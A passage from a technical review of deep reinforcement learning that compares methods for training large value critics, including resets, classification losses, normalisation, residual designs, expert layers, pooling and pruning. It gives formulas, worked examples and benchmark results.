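| SPR | Atari 100k | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | DeepMind Control | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | DeepMind Control, from images | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

For SAC and DrQ, the resets covered the actor, both critics and their target networks. The agents that learn from images kept their early layers, probably because good visual features take longer to relearn. Resetting the optimiser's averages made almost no difference, since they adjust quickly. Resets also helped when the new weights came from the original random seed, so the original starting weights did not cause the problem.

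The method is practical because the replay buffer is kept through each reset. Suppose SAC resets after 200,000 steps and makes 32 updates per step. In the next 5,000 steps, the new networks receive 160,000 updates on all the experience collected so far, including data the old networks could not use well. In the experiments, performance usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer at each reset made the results much worse.

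Resets helped most when agents reused data heavily. They raised SPR's performance by more than 40 per cent at four updates per step, and more than doubled SAC's at 32. They also enabled an agent that had been failing to balance a pole to succeed. About 2 per cent of the episodes in its buffer had already reached the goal, so better exploration would not have fixed the problem.

The main drawback of resets is a temporary fall in performance after each one, which could be dangerous on a physical robot. The method also needs a large replay buffer and a well-chosen interval between resets. On tasks that the agent was already learning well, such as making a simulated cheetah run, resets only interrupted its progress.

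Resets can also be used to train larger networks. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, the strong Atari 100k agent mentioned earlier, which uses an Impala encoder with layers four times the usual width. Its resets replace the final layers completely but move the encoder's weights only halfway towards new random values, which preserves some of what the encoder has learned. After each reset, BBF starts with ten-step targets so that rewards affect the new estimates quickly, then gradually shortens them to three steps to reduce noise in the targets.

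BBF's interquartile mean is 1.045, more than twice that of SPR with resets (0.478). But BBF also changed the discount factor, the weight decay and other settings, so this comparison can't isolate how much of the gain came from the larger network or the resets. The result still shows that a wide critic can learn from little data with a suitable training procedure.

### Predicting probabilities instead of one number

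Resets remove damage after it has happened. Changing the loss may prevent some of it. Farebrother and colleagues replaced the usual regression with classification, in which the critic assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible values, called bins. Its estimate is the average of the bins' values, weighted by their probabilities:

Q(s, a) = Σ p̂_i · z_i

Here z_i is the value of bin i and p̂_i is its predicted probability. The algorithm still computes a bootstrapped target, but then converts it into probabilities. A two-hot encoding divides the probability between the two nearest bins. If the bins are at whole numbers, a target of 2.3 puts probability 0.7 on the bin at 2 and 0.3 on the bin at 3, so the average is 2.3.

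HL-Gauss spreads the probability more widely. It centres a normal distribution on the target and gives each bin the share of the distribution that falls within it. Farebrother and colleagues usually set the standard deviation to 0.75 times the width of a bin. For a target of 2.3, the two encodings are:

| Bin | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
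| HL-Gauss | 0.008 | 0.135 | 0.462 | 0.340 | 0.053 | 0.002 |

Training minimises the cross-entropy between the target probabilities p_i and the predictions:

loss = −Σ p_i · log p̂_i

The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The network produces one score per bin, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient with respect to each score is then p̂_i − p_i, which always lies between −1 and 1. With squared error, the gradient with respect to the estimate is twice the error, so if a target jumps from 10 to 100, an estimate of 10 receives a gradient of size 180.

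A critic trained with classification can also predict 100 instead of 10 by moving probability to a different bin, without making its output ten times as large. On the image-matching task with γ = 0.99, Lyle and colleagues found that a two-hot loss appeared to remove the plasticity loss completely. With γ = 0, when there was no large constant to learn, the two-hot loss made the network so confident in its predictions that the loss spiked when the targets changed. Mixing a small uniform probability into the targets reduced this problem, which suggests one reason why spreading probability over more bins can help.

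### Do larger critics benefit more?

Farebrother and colleagues first compared the losses at the usual network size by training DQN on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each. HL-Gauss scored highest, and two-hot did worse than squared error. HL-Gauss also beat C51, an older method that uses cross-entropy to learn the full distribution of returns. HL-Gauss does not learn this distribution, since the spread in its targets is artificial. The loss may therefore matter more than learning the distribution.

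They then tested critics of different sizes:

| Test | Critic sizes | Squared error with larger critics | HL-Gauss with larger critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Atari games, one agent per game | 1 to 8 experts | Improved | Improved, and scored about 30% higher throughout |
| 63 variants of *Asteroids*, one agent | Up to 44 million parameters | Fell significantly | Rose slightly at the larger sizes |
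| 40 Atari games, one offline agent | Up to 80 million parameters | Levelled off | Kept rising |

In the test with experts, HL-Gauss had the same 30 per cent advantage regardless of their number, so it did not make extra experts more useful. The multi-task tests are better evidence that HL-Gauss helps with scaling, because performance kept improving with larger critics only when they used it. At the largest size, the agents performed 1.8 to 2.1 times as well with HL-Gauss as with squared error.

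HL-Gauss also raised the peak performance of a 60-million-parameter transformer by 67 per cent. The transformer learned from a fixed dataset of 500,000 episodes to control a simulated robot arm and pick up 17 kinds of kitchen objects among clutter. This shows that the loss helps a large critic, but the experiment used only one model size, so we cannot tell from it how the benefit changes with size.

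A larger critic can do worse even when it is trained with cross-entropy. Rainbow already uses C51's version of this loss, yet its score fell by about 40 per cent when Obando-Ceron and colleagues made its last hidden layer eight times as wide. Squared error can't, then, be the only reason larger critics fail. HL-Gauss might have reduced Rainbow's decline, since it scaled better than C51 in the 40-game test, but Farebrother and colleagues did not repeat the wider-layer experiment with it.

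### When the new loss helps

Farebrother and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to find the source of the gains. When they kept the softmax output, which limits the estimates to a fixed range, but trained it with squared error, it did no better than ordinary regression. Limiting the range is therefore not enough to produce the gains, and the cross-entropy loss matters.

They also varied the number of bins between 21 and 201 and the spread of the normal distribution. The best spread, measured in units of value, did not depend on the number of bins. HL-Gauss seems to work partly because it treats nearby values as similar, so training on a target of 2.3 also helps the network predict 2.5. A two-hot encoding makes less use of the order of the values.

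Noise in the targets explains part of the gain from HL-Gauss. When the researchers added noise to the rewards in an offline dataset, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error. In the usual Atari setting, the previous action replaces the agent's chosen action 25 per cent of the time. When the researchers turned this randomness off, the two losses performed about equally well across 60 games. At the usual network size, much of the advantage of HL-Gauss therefore seems to depend on an unpredictable environment.

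Moving targets matter too. In a supervised test, networks learned a complicated function of images plus a constant that rose in steps from 0 to 32. Networks trained with cross-entropy kept more of their ability to fit the new targets. This agrees with the earlier evidence on large targets, but the test changed the targets' size as well as moving them.

The most informative comparison used offline SARSA, in which the evaluated policy never changes, and most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that classification helps with the changing policy in Q-learning. But SARSA also avoids bootstrapping from actions missing from the dataset, and in the DR3 experiments, features became more alike when training bootstrapped from such actions. Classification might therefore help by limiting the damage from this bootstrapping. An experiment that evaluates a fixed policy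 while bootstrapping from actions outside the dataset could distinguish the two explanations.

Classification also produced more useful features. When Farebrother and colleagues froze the features of trained critics and learned a new linear layer on them, the features from HL-Gauss gave the best scores. *SingularClip* (2026) cites a 2025 study that attributes the success of categorical losses and normalisation to their effect on the conditioning of the Hessian, or how evenly the loss curves in different directions. This explanation would connect the benefits of classification to the flat directions that Prakash and colleagues observed.

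### A thousand layers without TD learning

Another approach removes bootstrapping as well as regression. Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to train the goal-reaching agents with up to 1,024 layers mentioned earlier. Their critic learns to recognise which goal followed from which state and action. One network turns the state and action into a list of numbers, another does the same for the goal, and the critic scores the pair higher the closer the two lists are.

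For each state-action pair in a batch, the correct goal is a state that the agent reached later in the same episode. Goals from other episodes serve as wrong answers. This is a contrastive objective:

loss = −log( exp(score of the correct goal) / Σ exp(score of each goal in the batch) )

Suppose the correct goal scores −1 and two others score −3 and −4. The softmax gives the correct goal a probability of about 0.84, so the loss is 0.17. Training brings the correct goal closer and pushes the others away. An actor can then choose actions that score highly for its given goal.

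The correct answer comes from a recorded episode, not the critic's own estimate, so a mistake in one prediction does not become the target for another. The policy still changes during training, and the agent still collects its own data. Very deep networks can evidently learn under both conditions, at least on these tasks, so neither condition is enough to make large networks fail.

TD regression is not necessarily the cause, because the contrastive agents differ from ordinary critics in other ways too. They use cross-entropy, residual connections and layer normalisation, each of which can help large networks even with bootstrapping. They also solve a narrower problem, since their critic only has to estimate how likely the agent is to reach a given state, whereas a Q-function must estimate the sum of arbitrary rewards over time.

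Critics trained with HL-Gauss, which keeps the bootstrapped targets, continued to improve with size up to 80 million parameters, so bootstrapping does not necessarily prevent scaling. Measuring the harm from bootstrapping alone would require training the same deep architecture with the same classification loss twice, once on recorded returns and once on bootstrapped targets.

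## Normalisation and residual connections in large critics

Many of the critics that improve with size combine normalisation with residual connections. The thousand-layer contrastive agents also use both, but they don't bootstrap. If the same components also let bootstrapped critics improve with size, some of the failures must come from the network's design and not only from its targets.

### A limit on the estimates

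Layer normalisation limits the enormous values that an ordinary ReLU critic can give to actions far from the data. If the d features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every input, their squares add up to d, so the feature vector φ always has length √d. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, which gives

|Q(s, a)| = |w · φ(s, a)| ≤ √d · ‖w‖

Layer normalisation limits the critic's value to at most ‖w‖√d, where ‖w‖ is the length of the final layer's weight vector and d is the number of features. With 512 features, √d is about 22.6, so if ‖w‖ is 5, no action can get a value above about 113, however extreme it is. A ReLU after the normalisation only shortens the feature vector, so the limit still holds. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) used this bound to explain why layer normalisation prevented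 severe overestimation of actions outside the data. Layer normalisation also weakens self-excitation, the loop between the actor and the actions that the critic overrates.

The bound does not make the estimates accurate, and w can still grow. If w becomes 100 times as long, the limit rises to about 11,300. Weight decay counteracts this growth. Suppose Adam moves a weight by at most the learning rate η at each update, while decay of strength λ shrinks it by ηλ times its current value. The two effects balance when the weight reaches 1/λ. With λ = 0.01, every weight could reach 100, and the limit on Q would be 512 × 100 = 51,200, so weight decay constrains Q only loosely. Weight normalisation is stricter because it rescales the weights to a fixed length after every update.

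Growing weights also slow learning in earlier layers. If normalisation follows a layer, multiplying that layer's weights by ten leaves the normalised output unchanged. But the gradient becomes a tenth as large and the weight vector ten times as long, so a step of plain gradient descent turns the vector only a hundredth as far. With Adam, the step turns it a tenth as far. The effective learning rate therefore falls as the weights grow, and a layer can gradually stop learning even while its activations stay in range.

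Tests on small critics support the basic idea. Yue and colleagues found that SAC with layer normalisation did as well on the Hopper and Walker tasks without a slowly updated target network as with one. With neither layer normalisation nor a target network, its scores stayed near zero. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added layer normalisation to TD3+BC, an offline version of TD3 that also imitates the recorded actions. Normalising the critic made training faster and more stable, but normalising only the actor worsened results on HalfCheetah. Each setting had only three runs.

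### A stability guarantee

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, proved that layer normalisation and a penalty on large weights can together make TD learning converge, even with off-policy data and no target network. Let g and g′ be the gradients of the estimates for the current and next pairs, δ the TD error, and v any direction in which the weights could change. TD learning is stable if, for every v,

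E[ γ (v·g′)(v·g) − (v·g)² ] + E[ δ · (curvature of Q along v) ] < 0

The first average extends the earlier condition for a single transition. In the two-state example, it is 0.98 for v = 1, so the values diverge. The second average is zero for a linear critic, because its estimates have no curvature.

Layer normalisation limits the first part. For the final layer, g is the feature vector φ, and Gallici and colleagues scale their normalisation so that φ has a length of at most 1. Write x for v·φ and y for v·φ′. Whatever x is, γyx − x² can't exceed γ²y²/4, the value it reaches at x = γy/2. Since φ′ is no longer than 1, y² is at most ‖v‖². In the simplest case, with no activation function after the normalisation, the final layer's contribution is therefore at most

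(γ²/4) · ‖v‖² ≈ 0.245 · ‖v‖² for γ = 0.99

This limit holds whichever policy collected the data. A penalty that pulls the final weights towards zero with a strength slightly above 0.245 cancels it, though the hidden weights need a small penalty too. The remaining terms shrink as the layer gets wider, so in this theory TD learning is stable beyond some finite width.

The theorem requires that the weights stay within a bounded region, the step sizes shrink over time, the data come from a fixed distribution, and the activation functions be smooth, which excludes ReLU. Convergence does not guarantee correct values, and the penalty itself distorts them. If a state always leads back to itself with a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the state's feature vector has length 1, the true value is 100. With a penalty of 0.245, the estimate settles at 1 / (0.01 + 0.245), or about 3.9. Gallici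 and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty sparingly. They needed it only on Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make TD learning diverge, and even there most of the stabilising effect came from layer normalisation.

### Q-learning without a target network

Gallici and colleagues built an agent called PQN that has neither a target network nor a large replay buffer. It plays many copies of a game in parallel, trains on a short stretch of play from all of them and then discards the data. Its targets mix rewards over several steps with the critic's own estimates:

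R(t) = r(t) + γ · [ λ · R(t+1) + (1 − λ) · max Q(s(t+1), a′) ]

This is the ordinary one-step target when λ = 0. Setting λ to 0.65 worked much better on ten Atari games, so layer normalisation was not the only reason for PQN's success. Removing layer normalisation clearly lowered the scores. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit across a batch of inputs, could also make them worse.

PQN needed some extra training frames to match Rainbow's median score on 57 Atari games, but it took a few hours per game instead of about three days. A version of PQN with a replay buffer of a million transitions reached the same final performance but took about six times as long. Standard PQN learns mostly from data collected by its current policy plus random exploration, so its results are less informative about methods that reuse a replay buffer heavily. Large normalised critics that use a buffer may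 still benefit from a target network, as the agent BRO did in tests.

### BRO, SimBa and SimbaV2

*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) introduced BRO, which builds on SAC. Its critic has about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual number. BRO also uses weight decay, periodic resets of all the weights, ten updates per step and extra exploration of actions with uncertain values. It averages its two critics' estimates instead of using the lower one.

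*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) changed only the network and its input, so that the design could fit into many existing agents. SimBa first rescales each observed number using its running mean and standard deviation. It then normalises the input to each block but leaves the shortcut around the block untouched, so a signal can reach the final normalisation without passing through any activation function. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced its successor, SimbaV2.

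For an input h, the three designs compute the following in each block. LN is layer normalisation, "unit" divides a vector by its length, and s and α are learned vectors that multiply element by element:

| Design | Output of one block | Critic sizes tested | Main benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | h + LN(W₂ ReLU(LN(W₁h))) | 0.55 to 26 million | 40 tasks |
| SimBa | h + W₂ ReLU(W₁ LN(h)) | 0.1 to 17 million, including the actor | 51 tasks |
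| SimbaV2 | unit((1 − α)h + α unit(W₂ ReLU(s W₁h))) | 0.3 to 17.8 million | 57 tasks |

In SimBa, W₁ widens the vector fourfold and W₂ narrows it back to its original width, so a block of width d has about 8d² weights. Two blocks of width 512 have about 4.2 million weights.

SimbaV2 normalises the weights as well as the features, rescaling the weight vectors to length 1 after every update. This keeps the effective learning rate steady. The critic uses C51's classification loss, which keeps the value estimates within a fixed range even if the learned scales grow. SimbaV2 also rescales the rewards to fit that range.

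Dividing an observation by its length would make (1, 0) and (2, 0) identical. SimbaV2 avoids this by adding a constant, usually 3, as an extra coordinate before dividing. The two inputs then become about (0.32, 0, 0.95) and (0.55, 0, 0.83).

The benchmarks combine the DeepMind Control Suite with other simulated tasks, such as moving a hand with artificial muscles. BRO reached more than 80 per cent of the maximum performance on 33 of its 40 tasks, compared with 18 for a version of SAC with resets and 32 updates per step. Its performance levelled off at about 5 million parameters.

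On three humanoid tasks, SAC with ordinary networks got worse as Lee and colleagues widened the actor and critic, while SAC with SimBa kept improving. On five hard tasks from HumanoidBench, a suite for a simulated humanoid robot, SimBa's performance levelled off as the critic grew, but SimbaV2's continued to improve. With two updates per step, SimbaV2 had an average normalised score of 0.892 over all 57 tasks, compared with 0.780 for SimBa, but the difference was small on the seven dog and humanoid tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite (0.729 compared with 0.706).

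### Which parts matter?

Nauman and colleagues put three kinds of critic into BRO and compared them on the dog tasks:

| Critic | Final return | Average estimate | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's own | 764 | 58 | 0.38 |
| Residual, with spectral normalisation | 74 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Plain | 167 | 120,000 | 60 million |

The spectrally normalised critic had a much lower average value estimate than the plain critic, but its return was even worse, so keeping the average estimate moderate was not enough for good performance. BRO's architecture was not enough by itself either, because it performed poorly in standard SAC.

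SimBa worked in standard SAC. On the seven dog and humanoid tasks, adding only residual connections to a plain network raised the average return by 50 points, and adding only layer normalisation raised it by 150. The full design raised it by 550, so the parts seem to reinforce one another. But the full design also rescales the observations, and removing that step substantially hurt performance, so some of the gain attributed to a better critic may come from better inputs.

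Lee and colleagues attribute SimBa's success to a bias towards simple functions. They measured how rapidly the outputs of untrained networks changed across a grid of inputs. Across 12 architectures, those with simpler initial functions tended to achieve higher returns, with a correlation of 0.54. But removing the observation scaling made the initial function simpler and the agent worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that their measure does not capture the benefit of scaling because it uses evenly spread inputs.

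In their measurements, plain networks had many more dormant units than SimBa, but also a higher feature rank on the easier tasks. Removing a single part of SimBa lowered returns without clearly worsening dormancy or rank, so neither measure can fully explain why the parts help.

For SimbaV2, the following changes had some of the largest effects on the average score over the 57 tasks:

| Version | Average score |
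|---|---|
| Full SimbaV2 | 0.892 |
| Inputs not scaled to length 1 | 0.809 |
| Inputs scaled without the extra constant | 0.810 |
| Squared error instead of classification | 0.846 |
| No reward scaling | 0.852 |
| Constant learning rate | 0.863 |

Each changed version had only three runs per task, and the 95 per cent margins are about 0.04 to 0.06, so the smaller differences are uncertain. A separate test removed the length normalisation but kept the classification loss and reward scaling. Performance then no longer improved at higher update-to-data ratios, which is more direct evidence that the normalisation matters.

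The studies disagree about classification and resets. Classification helped SimbaV2, but when Nauman and colleagues tried two forms of it in BRO, training became unstable and many runs did not finish. They also report that their largest critic, with 26 million parameters, did nearly as well without resets as BRO did with them. Lee and colleagues, however, found that BRO without resets scored below 300 points at every update-to-data ratio they tried. Critic size may explain the difference between the reset results.

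Later work has applied the designs in other settings. *V-Simba*, which learns control from images, performed worse without normalisation, residual connections, weight decay or the classification loss. *Momba* (2026) adapted SimbaV2 to agents with several objectives, but found no benefit from scaling the rewards to a variance of about 1 and left that step out.

### An early success on 40 Atari games

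Before these agents, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, had shown that a bootstrapped critic could perform better as it grew larger. They used CQL to train one network on 400 million transitions from 40 Atari games, in which play averaged 51 per cent of the human level. The network reached 78 per cent, while a transformer with more than twice as many parameters, trained to imitate high-scoring play, reached 31 per cent.

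Kumar and colleagues found that performance rose as the critic grew to about 80 million parameters, but only with certain architectures. They used ResNets, a family of image networks with residual connections, and added group normalisation, which rescales groups of units together. In earlier results, performance declined as Impala encoders were made wider. Impala also has residual connections, so these alone do not ensure that performance improves with size.

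They also fixed the length of the features at 1, an idea they took from the DR3 penalty on similar features. In tests on a few games, this raised the median score at all three network sizes:

| Network | Without fixed length | With fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet 34 | 50.9% | 78.0% |
| ResNet 50 | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| ResNet 101 | 80.4% | 98.0% |

Feature normalisation helped the smallest network most, so these results do not show that large critics need it more. The effect of the loss was more clearly related to network size. Across all 40 games, replacing squared error with C51's classification loss raised the median score by 12 points for ResNet 50 and by 39 points for ResNet 101. The main experiments had only one run per setting because of their cost.

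### Vanishing gradients

Bjorck and colleagues had blamed exploding gradients for the failure of deep networks. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found instead that gradients shrank as they passed back through the layers, so the early layers got almost no signal.

In one study, deep and shallow networks both learned to classify images well when the labels were fixed. When the labels changed periodically, the deep networks failed to recover and their gradients shrank. The same happened on Atari when the fully connected layers of PQN, DQN and Rainbow were enlarged, with networks of 2.4 to 80 million parameters. PQN already had layer normalisation, which did not prevent the collapse. Deeper networks also had more dormant units, lower feature rank and flatter loss surfaces.

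One remedy sends the image encoder's output directly to every later block, so gradients can reach the encoder without passing through all the blocks in between. In a network with five residual blocks, the average score on ten games rose from 0.25 to 0.58 of the human level as the number of blocks with this direct input increased from one to five.

The other remedy is Kron, an optimiser that accounts for the loss's curvature. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the weights are one unit from the minimum in both. The gradients are 1 and 0.01, so gradient descent hardly moves in the flatter direction. Dividing each gradient by its curvature gives a step of 1 in both. Computing the full curvature matrix is impractical, since it would have about 69 billion entries for a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, so Kron approximates it with much smaller matrices.

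Each remedy alone kept deep PQN networks trainable. With both, PQN improved on 90 per cent of the full set of Atari games, with a median improvement of 83 per cent. These tests used three runs per game. For the largest network, the Kron optimiser took 7 hours 42 minutes, compared with 1 hour 27 minutes for the usual optimiser.

These results show that better optimisation can rescue deep networks, but not that small gradients started the decline. Dead units block gradients, so the gradients may have vanished because the network had already failed. Adam-like optimisers also compensate for uniformly small gradients by enlarging the steps. However, multiplying the learning rate by 12 was the only alternative fix that raised the average score above random play, which suggests the steps were too small. The remedies also improved PPO, so the problem is not specific to bootstrapped Q-functions.

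### Width, depth and the actor

Even with SimBa, SAC and DDPG agents can get worse as their networks become wider or deeper, as Creus Castanyer and colleagues found on four dog and humanoid tasks. Replacing the optimiser with Kron reversed much of the decline. Their largest critic had eight blocks of width 2,048, or about 268 million weights by the 8d² estimate, far more than Lee and colleagues had tested.

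Creus Castanyer and colleagues also enlarged the actor, so the critic may not have caused the whole decline. Lee and colleagues had found that a larger actor tended to lower performance even when a larger critic improved it. Nauman and colleagues likewise found that larger actors brought little benefit and some harm. In SimBa's critic, extra width generally helped more than extra depth.

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from simulated bodies whose positions and speeds the agent observes directly. Much of it also comes from comparisons that change several things at once. *Mind the Phase* notes that its comparison of SimBa with plain networks can't isolate the effect of normalisation, because several other components differ. When Bu and colleagues added layer normalisation alone, it stabilised the values but did not raise returns in runs that were already stable.

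## Experts, sparse weights and attention

Widening only the last hidden layer lowered Rainbow's score by about 40 per cent, so the problem may be in the connection between the encoder and that layer rather than in the whole network. Several fixes share that connection's weights between inputs or remove most of them. Transformer critics that read the state as separate numbers have no such connection, but they can fail in how they combine their inputs.

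### How Soft MoE works

The encoder of an Atari agent turns the screen into a grid of features. Suppose the grid has 11 × 11 positions with 32 numbers at each. An ordinary agent flattens the grid into one list of 3,872 numbers and feeds it to a dense layer, which has a separate weight for every pair of input and unit. Soft MoE (soft mixture of experts) keeps the grid as 121 tokens of 32 numbers each and replaces the dense layer with several parallel layers, the experts. Each expert has one or more slots, which hold its inputs. The calculation has four steps:

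1. A learned matrix Φ gives every token a score for every slot.
2. For each slot, a softmax over the tokens turns the scores into dispatch weights. The slot's input is the average of all the tokens under these weights.
3. Each expert processes its slots and projects the results back to 32 numbers.
4. For each token, a softmax over the slots turns the same scores into combine weights. The token's output is the average of the experts' results under these weights.

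Here is the calculation for two tokens and two experts with one slot each. Each pair of numbers gives the value for slot 1 and then slot 2:

| Token | Scores | Dispatch weights | Combine weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 0.88, 0.50 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0.12, 0.50 | 0.27, 0.73 |

The expert with slot 1 processes mostly token A, and the other processes an equal mixture. The output for A then takes 73 per cent of its value from the expert with slot 1.

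Obando-Ceron and colleagues got a 20 per cent gain by going from one expert to eight, but this could have depended on the experts being large. To test this, they divided each expert's width by the number of experts, so that together the experts were no wider than the original layer. Rainbow scored about the same with these narrower experts. Even a single expert beat the ordinary network. Replacing the learned Φ with a random one lowered the score, so the way the layer mixes the tokens matters too.

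They also tried hard routing, which sends each token to only one expert. It helped Rainbow, but adding experts brought no further gain.

Both kinds of routing left almost no dormant neurons and kept feature norms small. They also raised the rank of the neural tangent kernel, meaning that gradients for different transitions were less alike. Since both kinds of routing had these effects, the effects can't explain why only Soft MoE improved with more experts. The best agent did not have the highest kernel rank, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues do not claim that any of these changes caused the higher scores.

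### Keeping the grid as tokens

Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), in *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL*, changed one part of Soft MoE at a time. They used Rainbow on the same 20 Atari games, with five runs per game:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Experts select single tokens instead of receiving weighted averages | Worse than Soft MoE, but well above the ordinary network |
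| As many slots as tokens, so experts need not specialise | Little change |
| Two of four experts removed during training | No change |
| One wide expert instead of several | About as good |
| Soft MoE's extra projection layer added to the ordinary network | No improvement |

Most of the experts were therefore redundant. The remaining difference from the ordinary network was that Soft MoE did not flatten the grid. To test whether this mattered, Sokar and colleagues removed the experts, applied one dense layer to each token separately, and then summed or averaged the results. In a simplified version of Rainbow, this alone could raise the score significantly, although the gain depended on the encoder and on whether they summed or averaged.

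With tokens, the layer applies the same weights at every position. In the example, a dense layer with 512 units has about 2 million weights after flattening but 16,384 with tokens. If the token-based layer learns to recognise a falling bomb on the left of the screen, the same weights respond to one on the right, whereas a dense layer after flattening has to learn the two cases separately.

Sokar and colleagues got the worst performance of all the schemes they compared when they shuffled the encoder's output in a fixed way before forming the tokens. Reordering whole tokens should make little difference, because the experts treat all positions alike. The harm probably came from mixing unrelated features within each token, so that a given shared weight no longer applied to the same kind of feature in every token.

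DQN is an important exception to this explanation, because it gained little from Soft MoE with either one expert or several. Rainbow and a data-efficient version of it gained clearly. Both use a classification loss, so the gains may depend on combining that loss with tokens. The explanation does fit the earlier finding that Soft MoE did not help SAC or PPO on tasks without images, where there is no grid to flatten. In a first test of SAC on a version of Atari with continuous controls, tokens did better than flattening.

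### Averaging over the grid

Sokar and colleagues also found that Soft MoE worked about as well with a single slot. In that case, the expert receives only one weighted average of the whole grid, and every token gets the same output because the softmax over one slot always gives a combine weight of 1.

Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned average with a plain one. Global average pooling (GAP) takes the mean of each feature over the H × W positions of the grid:

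g_c = (1 / (H · W)) · Σ F_c(i, j)

F_c(i, j) is the value of feature c at position (i, j). In the example, the dense layer now receives 32 numbers instead of 3,872.

They argue that the connection between the encoder and the dense layer, which they call the bottleneck, is the main reason larger image-based agents fail. When they made every layer of Rainbow's network four times as wide, dormant neurons were common in the dense layer but rare in the encoder. When they instead widened only the dense layer, to reach the same total number of parameters, the score fell by almost the same amount as when they widened every layer.

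This comparison does not fully rule out the encoder as a cause, because widening the encoder also gives the dense layer more inputs. In a more informative test, making the encoder deeper while keeping the widened dense layer improved performance dramatically, even though the network became larger still. The dense layer could evidently use its width when it received more abstract features.

Rainbow with GAP improved as its dense layer grew to eight times the usual width. GAP also helped at higher update-to-data ratios and on all 60 Atari games. Adding a dense layer hurt the ordinary network but not the one with GAP. At 100 million steps, GAP scored higher than pruning, weight decay, layer normalisation and Soft MoE with one expert, and it was the fastest to train of the architectural methods that were timed.

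This success may come partly from keeping the number of weights small. With 32 pooled inputs, a layer eight times as wide has about 131,000 incoming weights, compared with 2 million in the ordinary flattened layer. The result shows that a critic can use many more units, but is weaker evidence that the critic can use many more weights.

*Impoola* (2025), which independently proposed average pooling after the Impala encoder, gives another reason pooling might help. An average does not depend on where a feature appears, so the agent can apply what it learns in one part of the screen to the rest. Pooling could hurt in games where position matters, but it does not remove all information about position, because the encoder can, for example, learn separate features for different parts of the screen.

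Global average pooling (GAP) needs a spatial grid of features to average over. Sokar and Castro note that their findings may not extend to agents without image inputs, and the SimBa agents that performed worse as they got larger had no such grid.

### Pruning during training

Another approach keeps the connections but removes most of the weights. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, started with a full network and gradually deleted the weights closest to zero. If p is the fraction of the pruning period that has passed, the share of weights deleted so far is

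sparsity = final sparsity × (1 − (1 − p)³)

Pruning began 20 per cent of the way through training and ended at 80 per cent. With a final sparsity of 95 per cent, the schedule removes about 55 per cent of the weights in the first quarter of the pruning period and 83 per cent by the halfway point, which leaves the smaller network time to adjust.

The main tests used 15 Atari games, with five runs of 40 million frames per game. In a DQN agent whose Impala encoder was three times the usual width, pruning 90 or 95 per cent of the weights by the end of training raised the score by 33 per cent, and pruning 99 per cent did not lower it. As the encoder became wider, the scores of DQN and Rainbow fell steadily without pruning but rose steadily with 95 per cent sparsity, to about 60 per cent above the ordinary network for DQN and 50 per cent for Rainbow.

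The pruned networks could end up with fewer weights than the original. Tripling the width of two neighbouring convolutional layers gives nine times as many weights between them. If 5 per cent of these remain, the pruned layer has 0.45 times as many weights as the original.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tested whether the wide networks had declined because their learning steps were too large. They divided the learning rate by the same factor by which they had multiplied the width. This improved the unpruned networks, so step size probably explains some of the decline, but the pruned networks still did better.

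The final pattern of connections was not enough to produce the gain. A new network trained with this pattern from the start, using the original starting weights, did worse than both the pruned and the unpruned networks. Removing weights gradually seems to matter, perhaps because a full network is easier to train at first.

In the four games examined closely, pruning raised the feature rank, reduced dormancy and made gradients for different states less alike. It also lowered the overall size of the weights, though deleting weights does this automatically. However, ReDo (which repairs dormant neurons), resets (which restore plasticity), weight decay and a feature-normalisation method all scored below pruning at every width, and most of them got worse as the network grew.

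Pruning helped less in other settings. It did little for DQN with its original encoder and nothing for agents limited to 100,000 steps. It helped SAC on only two of five MuJoCo tasks, even with networks five times the usual width.

### Removing weights before training

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simpler method. They chose weights at random before training and removed them permanently. The layer's weight matrix W becomes

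effective weights = M ⊙ W

M is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices element by element. Larger layers lose a greater share of their weights.

They used SAC and DDPG with SimBa networks on hard humanoid and dog tasks, usually with eight runs per task. The default networks had about 4.5 million parameters and the large ones about 109 million, counting the actor and critic together. They removed between 10 and 90 per cent of the weights:

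| Network | Light sparsity | High sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Default, 4.5 million parameters | Modest gains | Much worse |
| Large, 109 million parameters | Some improvement | Best results, with returns up to 40% higher |

At 90 per cent sparsity, the large network has about 11 million weights and the default one has 450,000. This probably explains why the same sparsity helped the large network but hurt the default one. In a fairer comparison, Ma and colleagues kept the number of trainable weights at about 17 million, the same as in the best dense network, and increased the number of units or blocks. The larger, sparser networks did better.

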